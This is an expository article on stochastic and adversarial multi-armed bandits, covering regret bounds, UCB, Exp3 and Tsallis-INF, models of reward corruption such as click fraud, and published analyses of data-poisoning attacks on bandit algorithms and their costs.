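# Stochastic bandits with adversarial corruptions and best-of-both-worlds online learning

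## Learning by trial under random and adversarial rewards

A multi-armed bandit problem models repeated choice in which the chooser learns only about the option it takes. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which one to play each time. Thompson posed the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, since a doctor can give each patient only one of several treatments, and Robbins gave it its modern form in 1952. Websites now use bandit algorithms to pick advertisements, headlines and page layouts. In all these settings, trying a doubtful option (exploration) leaves less time for using the option that looks best so far (exploitation).

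Advertising makes a convenient running example, and Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses it too. A site has K advertisements and expects T visitors. Each advertisement is an arm, each visitor is a round, and T is the horizon. Round t goes like this:

1. The environment settles a reward X_{i,t} between 0 and 1 for every arm i. Here the reward is 1 if this visitor would click on ad i and 0 if not.
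2. The learner, without seeing those rewards, picks one arm I_t. It may use random numbers to do so.
3. The learner collects the reward of the arm it picked and sees that number only. Nobody finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different ad.

The protocol does not specify how rewards are generated. Bandit theory developed around two extreme assumptions, and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) surveys both. In the random (or stochastic) model, each arm has a fixed probability distribution, and every reward is drawn independently from it. In the adversarial model, the rewards can be arbitrary.

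### Regret and pseudo-regret

A raw count of clicks says little about the learner, because some sets of ads are simply bad. The usual yardstick is regret, the total reward of the best single arm minus the learner's total:

regret = max_i Σ_t X_{i,t} − Σ_t X_{I_t,t}

Regret is a random quantity, so most theorems bound some average of it. Expected regret averages the whole expression. Pseudo-regret takes the average first and the maximum second:

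pseudo-regret = max_i E[ Σ_t X_{i,t} − Σ_t X_{I_t,t} ]

The swap makes pseudo-regret smaller than expected regret. Take two ads that each get a click with probability 1/2, independently, and 100 visitors. Any learner averages 50 clicks, and so does showing either ad throughout, so the pseudo-regret is zero. But if both ads were shown to every visitor, one would usually get more clicks by luck, and the higher total would average about 52.8. Expected regret is therefore about 2.8. With a million visitors it is about 282, and it keeps growing like √T whatever the learner does. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi therefore prefer pseudo-regret for random rewards, because luck of order √T would hide the much smaller quantity that the algorithm controls.

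The weakness matters more when rewards in different rounds are correlated. Suppose a saboteur tosses one coin before the first visitor arrives. On heads, all 100 visitors click on ad A and none on ad B; on tails, it is the reverse. A learner that always shows A gets 100 more clicks than B would half the time and 100 fewer the other half. The two cases cancel, so the pseudo-regret is again zero, but the expected regret is 50. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, warn that runs with large negative regret can offset runs with large positive regret in this way. Pseudo-regret and expected regret are equal when an adversary fixes all the rewards in advance without randomness.

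For random rewards there is a handier formula. Write μ_i for the mean reward of arm i (for an ad, its click probability), μ* for the largest mean, and Δ_i = μ* − μ_i for the gap of arm i. If N_i is the number of times the learner plays arm i, then

pseudo-regret = Σ_i Δ_i · E[N_i]

So the whole problem under random rewards comes down to counting how often the learner plays each bad arm.

### Random rewards: intervals, elimination and optimism

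The obvious strategy of trying every ad once and then always showing the one with the best average can get stuck on a worse ad. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a two-arm example. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better by 1/4 on average. With probability 1/4, the single trial of arm 2 gives 0, and the learner never tries it again, losing an average of 1/4 in every remaining round. Expected regret over T rounds is therefore at least about T/16. Picking a random arm in some fixed share of rounds fixes this, but the learner then keeps losing reward on tests of plainly hopeless arms, and the regret bound Foster and Rakhlin prove for that strategy grows like T^(2/3).

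Better algorithms keep track of how far each average can be trusted. After n plays of an arm, Hoeffding's inequality puts the observed average within

r = √(2 ln T / n)

of the true mean, except with probability at most 2/T⁴. The range from average − r to average + r is the arm's confidence interval. With T = 1,000,000 the radius r is 0.53 after 100 plays, which is useless for click probabilities, and 0.053 after 10,000. The chance that any interval for any arm ever misses its mean is at most 2/T², and since such a failure costs at most T, the analysis can ignore it.

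Active arm elimination (Slivkins calls it successive elimination) uses the intervals in the most direct way. The learner plays all surviving arms in turn. Once the top of one arm's interval falls below the bottom of another's, it drops the lower arm for good. To see how long a bad arm i can last, note that it survives only while its interval still overlaps the best arm's. Overlap means that the two averages differ by at most 2r, and each average is off by at most r, so Δ_i ≤ 4r. Putting in the formula for r and solving for n gives

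n ≤ 32 ln T / Δ_i²

The algorithm plays a suboptimal arm i at most 32 ln T / Δ_i² times. The gap is squared because halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times the data. Each play adds Δ_i to the regret on average, so arm i contributes at most 32 ln T / Δ_i, and all the suboptimal arms together contribute on the order of Σ ln T / Δ_i. An arm with a small gap adds less regret per play, but it takes so many more plays to identify as suboptimal that it adds more regret in total.

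UCB (upper confidence bound) never eliminates an arm. In each round it plays the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. That end can be high because the arm's average reward is good or because the learner has hardly tried the arm, and both are reasons to play it. If the learner picks a bad arm i, the upper end of i's interval is at least that of the best arm's, which is at least μ*. It is also at most μ_i + 2r, so Δ_i ≤ 2r and n ≤ 8 ln T / Δ_i². Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved this bound for their version, UCB1, in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, up to a small additive constant and for every horizon. Earlier guarantees of this kind held only in the limit.

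A better learner could reduce the number of plays by a constant factor, but the number must still scale with ln T / Δ_i². The lower bound goes back to Lai and Robbins in 1985 and compares two worlds. In the first, ad i is worse than the best ad. The second is identical except that ad i is slightly better than all the others. The learner can distinguish the two worlds only by displaying ad i. In the second world, giving up on ad i by mistake causes regret of order T, so the learner has to reduce the probability of that mistake to roughly 1/T. After n displays the probability is roughly exp(−n · kl), where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data distinguish two distributions, so n must be about ln T / kl. For click probabilities near 1/2, kl is close to 2Δ_i², so the minimum is about ln T / (2Δ_i²) plays, one sixteenth of the upper bound proved for UCB1. Bubeck and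 Cesa-Bianchi describe refined versions of UCB that achieve this minimum.

The argument applies only to learners that do reasonably well in every world, because a program that always shows ad 3 has no regret when ad 3 is best.

The formula Σ ln T / Δ_i overstates regret when gaps are small. It grows without limit as the gaps shrink, but an arm with gap Δ_i can never add more than Δ_i · T to the regret. Slivkins combines the two bounds using a threshold ε. Arms with gaps below ε add at most εT in total, and the others add at most about K ln T / ε. Choosing ε to balance these terms gives regret of order √(KT ln T) whatever the gaps are.

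### Adversarial rewards: randomization and Exp3

Click probabilities may not stay fixed, since tastes drift, news breaks, and a competitor may be paying for fake traffic. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout in each round. The task is not hopeless, because regret still compares the learner with the best single arm over the whole game. An adversary that gives every arm zero reward therefore causes no regret.

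A learner that uses no random numbers cannot succeed here, because the adversary can run a copy of its code and compute its next choice. Losses, defined as 1 − reward, are easier to work with from here on. In every round, the adversary gives loss 1 to the arm that the learner is about to play. If that is arm 1, arm 2 gets loss 0; otherwise, arm 1 gets loss 0. The learner's total loss after T rounds is T. The losses of arms 1 and 2 add up to at most 1 in each round, so one of these arms has a total loss of at most T/2, and the learner's regret is at least T/2. The standard versions of UCB and active arm elimination are deterministic, so this bound applies to them.

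Randomizing breaks the attack, because the adversary may know the probabilities but cannot know the draw. It also gives the learner a way to estimate losses it never saw. Let p_i be the probability of playing arm i in this round. The learner records

estimated loss of arm i = (loss of arm i) / p_i if it played i, and 0 otherwise

Importance weighting estimates the loss of arm i as its observed loss divided by p_i, the probability of choosing it, when the arm is chosen, and as 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average, since p_i times the loss over p_i is the loss. For example, if a site shows an ad to one visitor in ten, and this visitor would ignore it (a loss of 1), the estimated loss is 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. The variance of the estimate grows like 1/p_i, however, and much of the later theory is about controlling it.

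Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", adds up the estimated losses L_i of each arm and plays arm i with probability proportional to exp(−ηL_i), where the learning rate η sets how sharply the learner reacts. The standard analysis bounds the pseudo-regret by

ln K / η + ηKT / 2

The first term comes from starting with equal probabilities. The second comes from the variance of the loss estimates. In any round, the sum of the squared estimates, weighted by the probabilities p_i, has expectation at most K, because one factor of p_i cancels. Setting η = √(2 ln K / (KT)) makes the two terms equal and gives √(2KT ln K), with the same constant as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's version. The original algorithm, in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), mixes in a little uniform exploration and has the constant 2.63 in place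 of √2. The factor √K arises because the learner sees only the chosen arm's loss; if it saw every arm's loss after each round, the regret would depend on K only through its logarithm.

Exp3 belongs to a family of algorithms called follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL). In each round, an FTRL learner picks the probability vector p that minimizes Σ_i p_i L_i + Ψ(p)/η, where the penalty Ψ is smallest when the probabilities are equal. Without the penalty, the learner would put all the probability on the arm with the lowest estimated loss, as the greedy rule does. If Ψ is the negative entropy Σ p_i ln p_i, the minimizer is the exponential formula of Exp3. Other penalties give different probabilities, especially for arms that look bad. With some penalties, the learner soon samples these arms very rarely, while with others it keeps sampling them at a modest rate. Audibert and Bubeck found in 2009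 that replacing the exponential with a suitable power function removes the ln K factor, which leaves pseudo-regret of order √(KT).

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least √(KT)/20, even when rewards are random. In the hard case, every arm is a fair coin except one, which is better by about √(K/T). Some arm gets at most T/K plays, too few to detect a bias that small, so a learner can miss the good arm and lose about √(K/T) in each of T rounds. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the logarithmic bound for UCB, because that bound fixes the gaps as T grows, whereas here the gap shrinks. Random rewards therefore allow regret below the √(KT) rate only when the gaps are large enough for the given T.

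### The two rates side by side

The table compares the rates without constants to the bounds with proven constants. It uses K = 10 ads, one best and the other nine each worse by 0.1, and horizons of one million and 100 million visitors.

| Quantity | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Σ ln T / Δ_i (random rewards) | 1,243 | 1,658 |
| √(KT) (adversarial rewards) | 3,162 | 31,623 |
| Proven bound for UCB1, random rewards | about 9,950 | about 13,270 |
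| Proven bound for Exp3, any rewards | about 6,790 | about 67,860 |
| Showing ads uniformly at random | 90,000 | 9,000,000 |

At a million rounds, the adversarial rate is about 2.5 times the random rate if constants are ignored. With the proven constants, the UCB1 bound is larger than the Exp3 bound, because the 8 in the UCB1 bound is loose. Both are upper bounds, and actual regret can be far lower, so their growth is more informative than their values. A hundredfold increase in traffic from there multiplies the adversarial rate by ten and the random rate by only 4/3. Even with the loose constants, the UCB1 bound drops below the Exp3 bound at around 2.4 million visitors.

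A site operator who does not know whether click probabilities are fixed has no clearly better choice between UCB and Exp3. UCB performs very well if they are fixed but can lose a constant fraction of T if they are not. Exp3 is safe in both cases, but its guarantee stays at order √T even when the probabilities are fixed. For some years it was an open question whether one algorithm could achieve UCB's rate for fixed probabilities and Exp3's rate otherwise, without advance information about the rewards. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) achieves both rates for pseudo-regret, up to constant factors, with an FTRL algorithm whose penalty differs from that of Exp3.

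Real traffic is seldom purely random or purely adversarial. Lykouris and colleagues take click fraud as their leading case. Most visitors are genuine and click with stable probabilities, but a competitor's bots keep triggering one ad and not clicking on it, so that it looks worse than it is. The random model does not account for the bots, and the adversarial model makes no use of the genuine visitors' stable click probabilities. If the total tampering stays within some limit, one would hope for regret close to the logarithmic rate plus a term that grows with that limit. How large does that term have to be, and can a learner achieve this regret without knowing how much tampering to expect?

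## What a corruption budget counts and what the adversary sees

How much regret a saboteur can cause depends on how one measures the sabotage and on what the saboteur knows when acting. Lykouris and colleagues settled both points in a protocol that later papers keep, with variations. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner fixes the probability of playing each arm.
2. The environment draws a true reward for every arm from that arm's fixed distribution.
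3. The adversary sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds. It may replace the rewards with any numbers between 0 and 1.
4. The learner draws an arm using the probabilities from step 1. It collects and sees the changed reward of that arm only.

The adversary can react to the whole history, but it acts before the learner draws an arm. This timing doesn't protect deterministic learners such as UCB and active arm elimination, because the adversary can predict their next arm from the history.

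Write X_{i,t} for the true reward of arm i in round t and Y_{i,t} for the reward after the adversary's change. The corruption in one round is the largest change to any arm, and the total over all rounds is

C = Σ_t max_i |Y_{i,t} − X_{i,t}|

Here is the calculation for five rounds with three arms.

| Round | True rewards | Changed rewards | Largest change | C so far | Arm played | Change the learner met |
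|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0, 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 1 | 0 |

Changing all three arms in round 3 adds no more to C than changing one arm in round 1. Changes to arms that the learner did not play count in full, so C is 2.9 even though the learner saw a changed reward only once. If every reward is a click or a non-click, C is the number of rounds in which the adversary changed at least one reward.

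One can also add up the changes separately for each arm, which gives 2.3, 1 and 1.6 in the table. Lykouris and colleagues show that the part of their regret bound due to arm i can use the larger of arm i's total and the best arm's total. If arm 1 is the best arm, the part due to arm 2 uses 2.3 instead of 2.9.

Papers also differ in how they treat chance. Lykouris and colleagues require the total corruption to stay below C however the random draws turn out. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, let C be the total corruption that actually occurs, which is random, and bound the regret in terms of it. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, compares expected losses before and after the change, so some tampering doesn't count as corruption. Suppose an ad gets clicks with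 probability 1/2 and the adversary reverses every outcome. Each reward changes by 1, so C equals T under the first two definitions, but the expected loss stays the same, so C is 0 under Ito's. The reversal doesn't hurt the learner either, because the ad still gets clicks with probability 1/2.

### Before or after the draw

The adversary in the protocol above is weak. A strong adversary sees which arm the learner drew before deciding what to change. Ito calls these two cases "oblivious" and "targeted" corruption. The term "oblivious" can mislead, because an oblivious adversary elsewhere in bandit theory fixes all rewards before the game starts, whereas a weak adversary can respond to the learner's past choices.

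An adversary can do more damage with the same budget if it sees the learner's choice before corrupting the reward. Suppose a site shows an ad to one visitor in 20, and a saboteur wants to spoil 50 of its displays. A weak adversary cannot tell which visitors will get the ad, so it has to change the ad's reward in about 1,000 rounds, which uses about 1,000 units of budget. A strong adversary waits for the displays and uses only 50. In general, if the learner plays an arm with probability p, a weak adversary needs 1/p times as much budget as a strong one to corrupt each observation of that arm. Randomization gives the learner no such protection against a strong adversary, so the guarantees against strong adversaries are worse.

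Click fraud by bots fits the weak model fairly well. A bot's instructions ("ignore ad A, click on anything else") are set before the site picks an ad, and each visit adds the same amount to C whichever ad the site shows, so C counts bot visits. Someone who can edit the site's click log is a strong adversary, because they can choose which entries to change and only those entries count toward C.

### Clean and corrupted regret

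When the adversary changes rewards, regret can be measured with the true rewards X (clean regret) or the changed rewards Y (corrupted regret). Lykouris and colleagues mainly bound corrupted regret, while Gupta and colleagues bound a clean pseudo-regret, the sum of the gaps of the arms played.

The two can never be more than 2C apart. To see this, fix an arm i and compare the learner with that arm only:

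clean regret against i = Σ_t (X_{i,t} − X_{I_t,t})

corrupted regret against i = Σ_t (Y_{i,t} − Y_{I_t,t})

Subtracting the first from the second and regrouping gives

Σ_t (Y_{i,t} − X_{i,t}) − Σ_t (Y_{I_t,t} − X_{I_t,t})

The first sum adds up the changes to arm i, and the second adds up the changes to the arms the learner played. In any round, neither change is bigger than the largest change to any arm. So each sum lies between −C and C, and their difference lies between −2C and 2C. Regret is the maximum over i, and changing every entry of a list by at most 2C changes its maximum by at most 2C. The bound holds in every run of the game, so it also holds on average. The argument doesn't depend on when the adversary acts, so it also covers strong adversaries.

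The factor 2 is necessary. Suppose two arms both have true reward 1/2 for ten rounds, and the learner always plays arm 2. In each round the adversary raises arm 1's reward to 1 and lowers arm 2's to 0, a corruption of 1/2 per round, so C = 5. Clean regret is 0 and corrupted regret is 10, a difference of 2C. Lykouris and colleagues remark that performance under the two objectives differs by at most C, which is correct for the learner's total reward but not for regret, because regret also depends on the best arm's reward, which the adversary can move in the opposite direction.

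Ito points out that the appropriate regret depends on whether the adversary changed the outcome itself or only what the learner observed. If a site recommends restaurants, building work next to one of them (an example from Lykouris and colleagues) spoils people's dinners there for a few weeks, so corrupted regret is the right measure. Clean regret is appropriate for a fake review, which changes only the site's data. Gupta and colleagues argue that fake clicks should be treated the same way as fake reviews.

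Bots complicate this a little, since clean regret assumes that every false reward replaced a true one, and a bot's visit involves no genuine visitor who could have produced a true reward. Gupta and colleagues also consider a version that leaves out the corrupted rounds. If there are C such rounds, leaving them out changes the clean regret by at most C, because each round contributes between -1 and 1.

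A strong bound on one kind of regret may imply only a weak bound on the other. Exp3's bound of √(2KT ln K) holds for corrupted pseudo-regret whatever C is, because the corrupted rewards are another adversarial sequence. For clean pseudo-regret, the same argument gives √(2KT ln K) + 2C, which is useless if C is a constant fraction of T. Gupta and colleagues explain that a learner can have low corrupted regret and high clean regret in the same run, because it can do badly on the genuine rounds and make up for it by beating the best arm on the corrupted ones. Clean regret of order C is unavoidable in the worst case.

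### Known and unknown budgets

An algorithm that is given C can allow for it, for instance by widening its confidence intervals. In practice, the operator enters an upper limit on C, and a cautiously high limit weakens the guarantee. The regret bound of the simplest algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues grows in proportion to this limit, even if nobody attacks. An operator who enters 10,000 and then faces 50 fake clicks gets the guarantee for 10,000.

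An agnostic algorithm takes no such input, and its guarantee depends on the corruption that actually occurred. The operator still cannot work out C afterwards. In the five-round table, for example, the learner's log is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, which is consistent with no corruption.

### Other limits on tampering

A corruption budget limits the total corruption but lets the adversary choose the timing. Other definitions limit the timing, and an attack on the first rounds shows the difference. Suppose visitors click on ad A with probability 0.6 and on ad B with probability 0.5, and the site expects a million visitors. In each of the first 200 rounds, a saboteur sets A's reward to 0 and B's to 1. Each of these rounds adds 1 to the total corruption C unless the true rewards were already 0 and 1, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. So C averages 160 and cannot exceed 200.

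The two regrets also differ under this attack. A learner that shows B for those 200 rounds and A in every later round has an average clean regret of 20 and an average corrupted regret of −200.

**Contamination at a fixed rate.** In models that go back to Peter Huber's 1964 work, each observation has the same probability ε of being contaminated. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) studies a bandit version in which contaminated rewards can come from any distribution and can be arbitrarily large. A logging error that records a reward of a million counts as one contaminated observation here, whereas C would grow by the size of the error. One such value ruins an average, so the algorithm uses medians. The paper measures regret on the clean rewards.

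Contamination at rate ε grows in total with T and keeps biasing the average however much data accumulate. A fixed amount of corruption C shifts an average of n observations by at most C/n, which shrinks as n grows. For clicks, an adversary can push A's observed click rate down to (1 − ε)μ_A and B's up to (1 − ε)μ_B + ε. The adversary can therefore make the two ads look identical if their true gap is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 0.053 at ε = 5%. Agrawal and colleagues derive a similar threshold for normally distributed rewards with variance 1, about 0.28 at ε = 10%. They also prove that a confidence interval for the true mean is impossible without some upper limit on ε, and CRIMED takes ε as an input.

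Papers on this model differ in how hostile they assume the contamination to be. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Mathieu, Basu and Maillard, 2024) assumes that it does not depend on the history of the game. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) defines three grades of adversary. The most powerful, called malicious, can choose when to contaminate based on the true reward, for instance only when a visitor would have clicked.

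*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) replaces the fixed probability with a cap, so that at every moment at most a fraction ε of any arm's rewards so far may be contaminated. The adversary knows even the future rewards, but it has to wait for enough rewards to accumulate before it can contaminate one.

*One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits* (Seldin and Slivkins, 2014) defines moderate contamination by limiting the number of corrupted observations in proportion to the gaps. As Zimmert and Seldin state the condition, by round t an adversary may have changed up to tΔ_i/4 observations of a suboptimal arm i and up to tΔ_min/4 of the best arm, where Δ_min is the smallest positive gap. Changes of size 1 then raise arm i's average by at most Δ_i/4 and lower the best arm's by at most Δ_i/4, so at least half the gap remains.

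The allowance grows linearly with time, so the total can be far larger than the budgets for which the C-based bounds stay logarithmic. Few algorithms have a guarantee that uses this allowance. Seldin and Slivkins proved one for their algorithm EXP3++. *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (Seldin and Lugosi, 2017) improved the algorithm's regret for purely random rewards, but with its changes only the worst-case adversarial bound covers moderate contamination. Zimmert and Seldin could not prove logarithmic regret for Tsallis-INF under moderate contamination and withdrew an earlier proof as incorrect.

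**Moving means with fixed gaps.** A stochastically constrained adversary, which Zimmert and Seldin credit to Wei and Luo (2018), may change the mean rewards from round to round, even in response to the learner's past choices, but must keep the difference between any two arms' means fixed. For example, a holiday might raise the click probabilities of A and B from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.7. If it lasts for 100,000 visitors, each arm's shift of 0.2 per round adds up to 20,000, but A is still better by 0.1 in every round.

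Real advertising may not exactly fit the stochastically constrained model, in which the adversary cannot change the gaps between arms. *Bandits with Adversarial Scaling* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme) models an ad's click rate as its fixed quality multiplied by a relevance factor that varies over time and is the same for all ads. Doubling that factor doubles the gaps between ads.

Zimmert and Seldin combine the two ideas by letting the means move and giving a second adversary a budget C. Their self-bounding constraint covers all these cases. It is a condition on regret with a constant that is 0 for a stochastically constrained adversary and 2C once the budget is added. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Partial Monitoring* (2022) gives the same constants for games where the learner sees only a signal related to its loss, and a constant of 2T when the losses in those games are arbitrary.

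The attack on the first 200 rounds changes about 120 of A's rewards and 100 of B's. The next table shows how many changes to A's rewards each definition permits.

| Limit | First 200 rounds | All 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Budget C = 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Each reward contaminated with probability 5% | 10 on average | 50,000 on average |
| Never more than 5% of an arm's rewards | 10 | 50,000 |
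| Moderate contamination, gap 0.1 | 5 | 25,000 |
| Stochastically constrained adversary | none that alter the gap | none that alter the gap |

Only the budget permits the attack, even though its total is by far the smallest among the limits that allow the gap to change. With 5% random contamination, the chance that all of the first 200 rounds are contaminated is about 1 in 10^260. Gupta and colleagues object to moderate contamination because it rules out nearly all corruption early in learning.

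*Towards Optimal Adaptive Wireless Communications in Unknown Environments* (2015), which adapts EXP3++ to radio transmission, avoids the objection by imposing the condition only from some round τ onwards, but it adds the regret of the first τ rounds to the bound. In the example, the allowance for ad A reaches 120 at round 4,800, and 4,800 rounds at a gap of 0.1 add 480 to the regret, three times the average C. The bound also has a start-up period of at least e^(4/Δ²) rounds. With a gap of 0.1 that is e^400 rounds, so the guarantee is not useful for a site with a million visitors.

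## Why a little corruption defeats standard stochastic algorithms

Suppose a site uses active arm elimination to choose between two ads with click probabilities 0.7 and 0.5 over T = 1,000,000 visitors. The algorithm alternates between the ads and drops the one with the lower average once the averages differ by more than 2r, where r = √(2 ln T / n) and n is the number of times each ad has been shown. Without corruption, this takes about 2,760 displays of each ad, and the regret is about 550.

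Now suppose a saboteur sets the better ad's reward to 0 every time the site shows it. The better ad's average stays at 0 while the other's settles near 0.5, so the algorithm drops the better ad once 2r falls below 0.5:

2√(2 ln T / n) < 0.5, which means n > 32 ln T ≈ 442

Only 70% of those displays would have earned a click without the attack, so the corruption is about 0.7 × 442 ≈ 310. The attack ends after 884 visitors. Every later visitor sees the worse ad, and the clean regret is about 200,000. Corrupted regret differs from clean regret by at most 2C, or about 620, so it is also about 200,000.

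The saboteur could succeed with less corruption by also setting the worse ad's reward to 1. The averages then differ by 1, and the algorithm eliminates the better ad after 8 ln T ≈ 111 displays of each, for a total corruption of about 133. The corruption needed also grows slowly with traffic. With 100 million visitors, the original attack needs about 413 units of corruption instead of 310, and the regret is 20 million.

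Lykouris and colleagues blame the short exploration phase, since algorithms of this type base most of their decisions on a few early observations. The damage is also large because elimination is permanent, so the site never collects the data that would show it had dropped the wrong ad. Suppose the saboteur stops after 300 displays of the better ad, having used about 210 units of corruption. The better ad survives, genuine clicks eventually outweigh the false zeros, and the algorithm drops the worse ad after about 4,625 displays of each, with a regret of about 925. With another 100 units of corruption, the algorithm would have dropped the better ad instead, and the regret would have reached 200,000.

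The attack needs little corruption because the ads alternate strictly, so even a weak adversary knows which one comes next and can corrupt only the rounds that show the better ad. If the site tossed a fair coin for each visitor, a weak adversary would have to falsify the better ad's reward in all of the roughly 884 rounds, for a total corruption of about 620, which is only twice as much. The elimination algorithms that withstand corruption benefit much more from randomization because they sample some of their data very rarely.

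### UCB can recover, but slowly

UCB never drops an arm, which sounds safer. In UCB1 the radius is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the current round, so an arm that the learner neglects slowly becomes more attractive again. After k false zeros, the better ad has an average of 0 and gets another display only when its radius exceeds the worse ad's 0.5 (ignoring the worse ad's own small radius). That happens at about

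t = e^(k/8)

UCB1 returns to the better ad around visitor 22,000 after 80 zeros and around visitor 268,000 after 100. After 111 zeros, it does not return within the first million visitors. Each extra zero lengthens the time away by 13%. Stopping at 80 zeros causes a regret of about 4,400, while continuing to 111 causes about 200,000 with a total corruption of about 78. Defeating UCB1 therefore takes less corruption here than defeating elimination, because UCB1 moves away from an arm with low observed rewards sooner.

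### What an attack costs in general

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker that sees the chosen arm and its true reward, then subtracts any amount before the learner receives the reward. The attacker doesn't know the arms' means. It tries to make the learner play an inferior target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the size of the attack is the sum of the changes. The rewards may take any real value, with noise no heavier-tailed than a normal distribution of standard deviation σ.

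This adversary is strong, but a weak one could do the same damage to a predictable learner such as UCB with the same amount of corruption.

Suppose the attacker knows the means and wants the learner to favor a target arm. Let D_i be the amount by which arm i's mean exceeds the target's, or zero if arm i is worse. Whenever the learner plays an arm i other than the target, the attacker subtracts slightly more than D_i from the reward. The learner now faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm, so a learner with logarithmic regret plays the other arms only about log T times. The attacker corrupts rewards only in those rounds, so the total corruption is of order Σ D_i log T. Raising the target's rewards instead would require corruption in nearly every round.

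Jun and colleagues get close to this without knowing the means. After each play of another arm, their attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. They analyze two learners:

- **ε-greedy** plays the arm with the highest average, except in a share of rounds proportional to 1/t, when it picks at random. The attack costs order Σ D_i log T, plus a smaller term of order √(log T) from the noise.
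- **UCB**, in their version, adds a bonus of 3σ√(ln t / n) to each average. If the attacker keeps an arm's average a further m below the target's, the learner plays that arm at most 2 + 9σ² ln T / m² times. Setting m = σ gives a cost of order log T. An attacker that knows T can set m = σ√(ln T), which caps the plays at 11 per arm and brings the cost down to order √(log T).

In one simulation of UCB over ten million rounds, the learner played the inferior arm 156 times without an attack and in all but two rounds with one.

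These attacks require knowing which algorithm the learner runs. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed that requirement. Their attacker keeps its own averages of the true rewards, computes an upper confidence bound on D_i, and subtracts that bound whenever the learner plays arm i. With high probability, the attack works against any learner whose regret is logarithmic, using total corruption of order log T. In simulations against UCB, it used much more corruption than the attack Jun and colleagues tailored to that algorithm. It also needs a strong adversary if the learner randomizes, so the result is compatible with algorithms that are robust to weak adversaries.

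Liu and Shroff also consider a site that collects clicks all day and updates its algorithm at night. An attacker with access to the stored data can look for the smallest edit that makes the learner choose the target arm next. For UCB this is a quadratic program, which off-the-shelf software can solve. They also attacked ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm from a distribution that narrows as data accumulate, then plays the arm with the highest draw. They ran 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 stored rewards each, always promoting the worst arm, and every attack succeeded. The size of the edit relative to the reward data (both measured as the root of the sum of squares) stayed below 10% for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. UCB probably needed the smallest edits because a rarely played target already carries a large bonus.

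Jun and colleagues had left open whether an attacker that doesn't know T could also keep its total corruption below log T against UCB. Zuo (2020) showed that it can in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*. The attack multiplies its safety margin by e each time the learner returns to an arm. UCB's bonus never exceeds 3σ√(ln T), so the margin overtakes it after about ½ ln ln T plays. For a million rounds that is 1.3, which rounds up to 2, and in Zuo's simulations the learner never played a non-target arm more than twice. With two arms, a lead of 1 and σ = 1, the average total corruption was 15.9, compared with 241.7 for the earlier attack. A similar attack on Thompson sampling used 19.7.

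The attacker can't do much better than this. To keep UCB away from an arm it has played N times, the attacker must push down its average by about D + 3σ√(ln T / N). That takes N times as much in total:

N·D + 3σ√(N ln T)

The total rises with N, so it is smallest for a single play, where it is still of order √(log T). Zuo makes this precise for two arms with normal rewards. If the attacker's total corruption is less than D + 0.22σ√(ln T) − 1, then with probability 0.9 the learner still plays the better arm in more than 1/26 of the rounds. For ε-greedy, the lower bound is of order log T, because random exploration forces about log T plays of the better arm and the attacker has to offset that arm's advantage each time.

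| Learner | Attack | Cost as T grows | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | Jun and colleagues | log T | log T |
| UCB, attacker doesn't know T | Jun and colleagues | log T | √(log T) |
| UCB, attacker knows T | Jun and colleagues | √(log T) | √(log T) |
| UCB, attacker doesn't know T | Zuo | √(log T) | √(log T) |
| Thompson sampling | Zuo | √(log T) | √(log T) |
| Any learner with log T regret | Liu and Shroff | log T | none proved |

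The table leaves out constants and log log T factors, and the lower bounds are Zuo's.

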